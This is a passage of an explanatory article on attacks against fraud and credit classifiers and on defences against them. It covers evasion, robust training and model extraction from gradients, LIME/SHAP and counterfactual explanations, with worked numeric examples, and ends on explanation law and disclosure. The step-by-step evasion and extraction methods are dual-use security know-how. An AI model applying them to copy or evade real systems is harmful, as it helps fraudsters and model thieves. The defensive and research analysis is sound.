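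Training can also take the attacker into account. An ordinary decision tree uses the threshold that best separates the training records. The robust trees that Hongge Chen and colleagues proposed in 2019 use the threshold that best separates the records after an attacker has moved them. Suppose honest payments have sizes of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.9, thefts have sizes of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.6, and a thief can reduce a payment by 0.3.

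| Threshold | Errors without an attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.95 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.6 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary tree's threshold is 1.95, so it misses two of the three thefts, which fall below it. The robust tree catches every theft with a threshold of 1.6, but it always flags the honest payment of 1.9.

Some defences measure what it would cost an attacker to change a record, rather than how far the record would move, because distance is often a poor guide to what an attacker can do. Suppose lowering x1 by one unit costs a thief 1, because splitting payments is easy, while lowering x2 by one unit costs 5, because cooperative merchants are rare. Under the original formula, the thief can lower x1 by 1/3 at a cost of 0.33 or lower x2 by 1/4 at a cost of 1.25, and will choose x1. If the bank changes the score to x1 + 5·x2 − 6, the payment at (2, 1) still scores 1, but both routes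 now cost 1. The L2 margin falls slightly, from 0.2 to 0.196, but the cost of evasion triples, so it is no longer worth disguising a theft that would gain less than 1.

In 2021, Yizheng Chen and colleagues trained tree ensembles for security applications to account for how hard each feature is for an attacker to change. The method relies on the defender's estimates of that difficulty, which go out of date when attackers find an easier way to change a feature. It can also reduce accuracy, because the features that are hardest to fake may not be the ones that best predict fraud.

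Another option for records is to vote over random subsets of the features, as in the classifiers that Wang and Jia explain. In the earlier example of a ten-word message and three-word subsets, changing one word could affect only 30% of the votes. If 85% of the subsets vote "spam", at least 55% still do after the change, so the prediction is certain to hold. Changing two words could affect about 53% of the votes, so the prediction is no longer guaranteed. This defence is useful against an attacker who can fake a few fields completely, but each prediction can take more than 1,000 runs of the model.

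### Guarantees and costs

| Defence | What it guarantees | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Nothing proven | About nine times the work per training step, and lower ordinary accuracy | Larger changes, other kinds of change, new attacks |
| Randomised smoothing | No L2 change shorter than R alters the answer, with high confidence | Often 1,000 or more runs per decision | Records altered before they arrive |
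| Voting over feature subsets | No change to a few features alters the answer | Often 1,000 or more runs per decision | Small changes to every feature |
| Robust single tree | An exact margin for each record | A simpler, often less accurate model | Changes beyond the margin |
| Cost-based training | Nothing beyond the cost estimates | Less use of features that are easy to fake | Cheaper ways to fake a feature |
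| Query detection | Nothing proven | Stored fingerprints and false alarms | Surrogate models and adapted searches |
| Random answers and rate limits | Nothing proven | Wrong or delayed answers for honest users | Patient attackers and surrogate models |

A bank can combine several of these defences, for example training a robust ensemble and monitoring queries. It should test the ensemble with the monitoring switched off and give the testers full access to the parameters. Otherwise a detector that blocks the test attacks could make a fragile model look robust, and the bank would discover the weakness only when an attacker used a surrogate model to get around the detector.

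## Can explanations be given without revealing the boundary?

An attacker can train a surrogate on a model's answers, then search the surrogate instead of the real model for the nearest crossing of the decision boundary. Explanations can make copying the model faster because they contain more information than a label, but how much they help depends on the kind of explanation.

The surrogate has to be accurate close to the boundary. When two models have similar boundaries, the inputs on which they disagree lie between those boundaries, close to the inputs the thief is looking for. Suppose the thief's copy of the fraud filter has the right weights but puts the boundary at 3·x1 + 4·x2 = 9.1. On the copy, the nearest crossing from (2, 1) is about (1.892, 0.856), which scores 0.1 on the real filter and gets flagged. The thief can allow for such errors by moving further, to (1.85, 0.8), which scores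 −0.25 and isn't flagged. Studies of this copying, known as model extraction, mostly report fidelity on ordinary inputs, which doesn't guarantee that the copy's nearest crossing will also cross the real boundary.

### One gradient can reveal a linear model

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied services that return the gradient of the score as an explanation. For a linear score, the gradient is the list of weights. If the bank returned (3, 4) along with the score of 1 for the payment at (2, 1), the thief could work out the constant, 1 − 6 − 4 = −9, and so recover the whole filter from one query. For a linear classifier of 784-pixel images of digits, one query with a gradient replaces 784 queries without one.

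A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units takes more work. Its gradient stays constant until a unit switches on or off, and then jumps. The attacker picks a random line through the input space and uses bisection to find each jump. The difference between the gradients on the two sides gives the weights of the unit that switched, apart from their sign. The attacker then finds the signs by solving a set of linear equations. In the earlier example of a score with a kink, the gradient changes from (3, 4) to (5, 0). The difference is (2, −4), so the kink lies along 2·x1 = 4·x2. With h hidden units, the number of queries grows roughly as h·log h, however many features the input has. Without gradients, it grows at least in proportion to h times the number of features.

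For other networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original. A copy of a small image network reached 95% accuracy on digits after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. On CIFAR-10, copying the same kind of network took 100 queries with gradients instead of 10,000 without, and copying two larger networks took about a tenth as many queries with gradients as without. Averaging each gradient over noisy copies of the image, a common way to reduce noise in attribution maps, had almost no effect on the attack.

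### Copying a model with LIME and SHAP

Most services that explain decisions about tabular data would use a method like LIME or SHAP instead of raw gradients. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) describes an attack designed for this setting. The attacker knows the type of model and the range of each feature, starts with a few example records of each class, and receives a label and an explanation for every query.

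By default, LIME's software divides each numerical feature into ranges, and the explanation names the range the record falls in. For the payment at (2, 1), it might give "x1 above 1.4". Autolycus takes the three features with the largest attributions and creates new records, each with one of these features moved just past the edge of its range, for example x1 to 1.39. It queries these records, explains them, and repeats the process, limiting the number of records in each class so that common classes don't displace rare ones. SHAP gives no ranges, so the attacker has to choose the size of each step. When the query budget runs out, the attacker trains the surrogate on all the labelled records.

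The table compares Autolycus with earlier attacks that recover a model exactly. Iris is a small dataset of flowers, and Adult contains census records.

| Model copied | Queries, Autolycus | Fidelity, Autolycus | Queries, exact attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, decision tree | 10 | 100% | 246 |
| Iris, logistic regression | 100 | 100% | 644 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 1,000 | 99.8% | 1,485 |
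| Adult, decision tree | 1,000 | 93.7% | 18,323 |

Autolycus needs less information than the exact attacks, which require extras such as confidence scores or identifiers for the branches of a tree. But its 100% figure measures only agreement on test records, and a copied tree can still be wrong on branches those records never reach. The comparison also doesn't show what the explanations contributed, because the attacks search in entirely different ways.

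### Rankings, range edges and values

Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, tested the components of Autolycus separately. They ran the same search on all 30 combinations of six datasets and five model types, replacing one piece of information at a time.

Following the feature rankings gave the attack no general advantage. Average fidelity was 0.16 percentage points higher when the attack chose features at random than when it followed SHAP's ranking, and 0.64 points higher than when it followed LIME's. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Results varied widely between models. Compared with random choice, SHAP's ranking raised fidelity by 9.8 points on one model and lowered it by 11.2 points on another.

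Using the edges of LIME's ranges raised average fidelity by 6.7 points compared with moving each feature by 1 from its current value, and by 40.9 points for logistic regression on crop data. Part of the gain on crop data may come from the weakness of the comparison method, since a step of 1 hardly changes a reading near 100.

However, these edges contain no information about the model. By default, LIME puts them at the quartiles of its background data, although Oksuz and colleagues call them decision boundaries. An edge at 1.4 would mean that a quarter of payments are larger than 1.4, while the filter's decision for a payment with x2 = 1 switches at about 1.67. Anyone with a sample of payments can estimate the quartiles. When Magara and colleagues gave the attacker edges calculated from its own data, the attack did just as well. For the crop model, one record per class was enough for a gain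 of 40.7 points. The service's edges were clearly better only when the attacker had records from fewer than half the classes, and then by 5.4 points on average.

Magara and colleagues used these findings to build Cutpurse, an attack that works without requesting explanations. It first generates records that differ as much as possible from those it already has, then bisects between pairs of records with different labels, and finally explores outwards using its own range edges. The table gives average fidelity after at most 1,000 queries (100 for one dataset included in the last row).

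| Model copied | No explanation | Ranking only | Ranking and edges (Autolycus) | Cutpurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, logistic regression | 38.9% | 39.5% | 80.4% | 91.6% |
| Crops, decision tree | 40.0% | 39.7% | 77.6% | 89.9% |
| Handwritten digits, logistic regression | 57.2% | 48.9% | 67.5% | 86.1% |
| Adult, decision tree | 64.4% | 68.4% | 71.0% | 71.2% |
| Nursery applications, nearest neighbours | 69.0% | 80.5% | 81.5% | 71.0% |
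| Average of all 30 | 68.8% | 69.6% | 76.3% | 80.1% |

Withholding the edges would therefore stop Autolycus on the crop data but not an attacker who adapts. Cutpurse does worse than Autolycus on purely categorical data, like the nursery applications, because quartiles are meaningless for such data. It also relies on realistic starting records, knowledge of the model's type, and a service that returns both probabilities and labels.

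Autolycus does much worse here than in its original tests. On the Adult decision tree, for example, it scores 71.0% instead of 93.7%. One reason is that Oksuz and colleagues reported the result for the surrogate that best matched the target on the test data, whereas Magara and colleagues averaged over several surrogates. The original test also used SHAP with five starting records per class, while this one used LIME with one record per class.

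Magara and colleagues tested how the order of the attributions helps an attacker choose features, but the values themselves can reveal much more. If the average payment is (1, 0.5), the SHAP values are 3 and 2 for a payment at (2, 1), and 6 and 6 for one at (3, 2). Each feature is higher by 1 in the second payment, so the increases in the SHAP values, 3 and 4, are the filter's weights. The thief doesn't need to know the averages. Two such explanations would reveal all the weights of any linear model with independent features, even if it had hundreds of features.

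Counterfactuals also reveal a lot about the boundary. If the bank always returns the nearest boundary point in L2 distance, the move from (2, 1) to (1.88, 0.84) gives the thief a point on the line and the direction perpendicular to it, which together define the whole boundary. With L1 distance, two explanations for different payments are enough. *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of 25 studies, reports that one attack copied a model of the Adult data with about 93% fidelity from 1,000 counterfactual queries. Another recovers decision trees exactly if the service returns the best counterfactual within any region the attacker names.

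### XRand: swapping the top features

A provider can add randomness to an explanation so that an attacker can't tell which features matter most. *XRAND* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) does this for a malware detector that returns SHAP values and accepts programs from the public as training data. It is designed to stop an attacker who adds up the SHAP values over many queries to find the features that most suggest a harmless program. The attacker then plants those features in training examples, so that the retrained detector lets through any malware that has them.

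XRand first adds up the SHAP values over the provider's own data and ranks the features. Each of the top k features either keeps its place or swaps with one of the next τ features. It keeps its place with probability

p = e^β / (e^β + τ − 1),

and otherwise the defence favours swaps that do the least damage to the explanation's accuracy. The provider makes these swaps once and keeps them, so an attacker can't average them out by asking repeatedly. In the second step, XRand takes the SHAP values for each new query and finds the smallest adjustment that respects the swapped order while still approximating the model near that input.

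The setting β depends on a privacy budget, ε. Local differential privacy requires that the probability of publishing any given result differ by at most a factor of e^ε between any two possible true explanations. A smaller ε therefore causes more swapping and gives the attacker less information. In one test where attackers poisoned 1% of the training data, setting ε to 1 reduced the share of their malware that evaded detection from 77.8% to 10.2%.

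Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the explanations remain faithful, but their measure could hardly have detected a loss of faithfulness. With τ at 50, as in their tests, even a feature with a budget of 1 to itself keeps its place at most about 5% of the time. Nearly all of the top ten features therefore drop out, and others from the top 60 replace them. The measure erases the top 20% of 2,351 features, about 470, and checks how much the prediction changes. Swaps within the top 60 barely change that group. But they would matter to a refused applicant who received only the top three reasons, since all three would probably be wrong.

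Nguyen and colleagues didn't test XRand against model extraction. Since rankings gave Autolycus no general advantage, there is little reason to expect scrambling them to stop the attack.

### FaithfulDefense: true but narrow rules

Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, take the opposite approach and never give a false explanation. Their defence, FaithfulDefense, protects models that consist of rules and refuse anyone who matches at least one. If a lender explains a refusal by quoting the rule "income under 5K", an attacker learns that everyone with such an income is refused. FaithfulDefense might instead give "income under 5K and age 20 or less", which is also true but covers far fewer people.

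The defence works as follows:

1. It checks whether an explanation it has already given covers the new applicant. If so, it repeats that explanation and reveals nothing new.
2. Otherwise, it finds a rule that the applicant matches and lists the other conditions that are true of the applicant, such as their age or savings.
3. It adds up to three of those conditions to the rule, choosing the ones that leave the fewest matching records in the training data.

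Finding the best combination can be slow, so a faster version adds one condition at a time and usually takes less than a tenth of a second.

Zhong and colleagues tested the defence on three credit datasets: one from the credit-scoring company FICO, German Credit, and a set of loan applications. The attacker could send 2,000 queries and knew how each feature was distributed. The attacker's copy refused anyone who matched an explanation the attacker had collected, and used a trained surrogate, such as a small decision tree, for everyone else. On the FICO and German data, copies made under the defence were usually less accurate than copies made when the lender quoted its rules in full, even after all 2,000 queries. Sometimes they were about as inaccurate as copies made without explanations.

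The advantage was much less clear on the loan applications. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the defence works better on larger datasets, but German Credit has only 1,000 applicants, so size is unlikely to be the whole reason. Against an attacker who adjusts one feature at a time, FaithfulDefense sometimes leaked slightly more than LIME after the first 1,000 queries, because true explanations are reliable enough for the attacker's copy of the model to use as rules, while LIME's were often wrong. On the FICO data, 19.78% of the applicants whom the model would approve matched a LIME explanation for a refusal, and none matched one from FaithfulDefense.

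The extra conditions can mislead the applicant. A 20-year-old who reads "income under 5K and age 20 or less" might wait a year, reapply and be refused again. Zhong and colleagues reply that the lender could split its rule in two, one for people aged 20 or less and one for everyone older, and the new model would make the same decisions. The explanation would be true of that equivalent model, but it still gives age as a reason when age made no difference. They recommend a notice that other reasons may exist, but this doesn't correct the problem, and they ran no tests with applicants.

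### Evidence on other defences

The 2026 survey finds that most defences have evidence of working against only one or two kinds of attack. The table combines its findings with the tests of Autolycus.

| Defence | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise on LIME's range edges | Copying a tabular model | Copies became slightly more accurate |
| Small deliberate changes to explanations | Copying an image classifier | The attack's accuracy changed by 0.65 points at most |
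| Counterfactuals with differential privacy | Copying through counterfactuals | Fidelity fell towards the level without counterfactuals, and the advice kept some of its use |
| Training with differential privacy | Finding out who was in the training data | Less leakage, but often worse predictions and explanations |
| Query budgets | Repeated queries | Slower copying, unless the attacker uses many accounts |

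Adding noise to the explanations helped the Autolycus attack because it led the search to more varied records. Oksuz and colleagues could disrupt the attack with stronger noise, but this made the explanations useless, and some gave impossible ranges. Training with differential privacy protects the people in the training data, but an attacker can still copy the model.

Withholding explanations doesn't fully remove the risk either. According to the 2026 survey, attackers who derived their own explanations from a model's predictions kept part of the advantage. A stored explanation can also expose the person it describes. For a linear model with exact SHAP values, someone who obtains another customer's explanation can work out that customer's data, so providers need to control who can read stored explanations.

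### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused applicants a right to the specific reasons for the refusal, which lenders send in an adverse-action notice. Zhong and colleagues quote Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who said in 2022 that this right is "not diminished" when a company uses an algorithm it doesn't understand. The lender's duty comes from the Act, so it doesn't depend on whether the bureau stands by that statement.

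Zhong and colleagues read the law as requiring explanations that reveal the model's actual reasoning. The official commentary on the Act's implementing regulation has long required less. It lets a lender name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how it counted against the applicant, which gives an attacker very little information. But the commentary also requires the stated reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered, which is a problem for FaithfulDefense. A lender whose model ignores age would take a risk by giving age as a reason, especially since the Act restricts age discrimination.

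European law requires more detail. In case C-203/22, an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the General Data Protection Regulation requires the company that makes such an assessment to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it. The court suggests telling customers how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation and so reveals information about the boundary.

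A company can't refuse access simply by calling the information a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National laws may not set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers systems that the Act lists as high-risk, which include credit scoring but not financial fraud detection. A refused borrower could use this right, but a customer whose payment a fraud filter had blocked generally could not. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, including the section that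 defines them, so whether applicants can already rely on Article 86 depends on the amendment's final text.

### How much to disclose

One argument for full disclosure is that it helps the people who receive the decisions. Zhong and colleagues note that a true explanation lets them correct mistakes in their data, appeal, take legal action or improve their position. If the model itself were published, anyone could check it for discrimination, and the tricks that hide a biased model from LIME or SHAP would no longer work. Secrecy also protects models less than it seems to, since Cutpurse copies many tabular models without any explanations. A bank that withholds its reasons may therefore inconvenience honest customers more than it does a determined attacker.

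Milli and colleagues list three reasons for keeping a model secret: its commercial value, the risk that people will game it, and the risk that it will leak data about the people it was trained on. Zhong and colleagues add that lenders who fear copying may avoid simple rule-based models and use opaque ones, whose explanations are less reliable. Full disclosure would also let an attacker find the nearest point on the decision boundary without querying the model. Without full disclosure, copying a model still takes effort, and the attacks on tabular models mostly assume hundreds of queries to an online service. A loan applicant usually gets one letter per application, so a group of applicants would have to pool many letters to copy a lender's model.

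How much to explain depends on how easily people can fake what the model measures. A lender can verify income and debts, so an applicant who follows its advice will often have to make a real change. Thieves can easily split payments to get past a fraud filter, which is a good reason to tell the customer less and let them confirm the payment in another way. In both cases, an auditor can examine the full model in confidence, much as the European court allows for trade secrets.

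A lender can also hide the exact boundary by advising a larger change than the applicant needs to make. In the earlier example, the model approves anyone with debts below €12,000. The lender could truthfully tell an applicant who owes €13,000 that debts below €10,000 would be enough. An attacker would learn only that the boundary is between €10,000 and €13,000, but the applicant would pay off about €3,000 when about €1,000 would have been enough.
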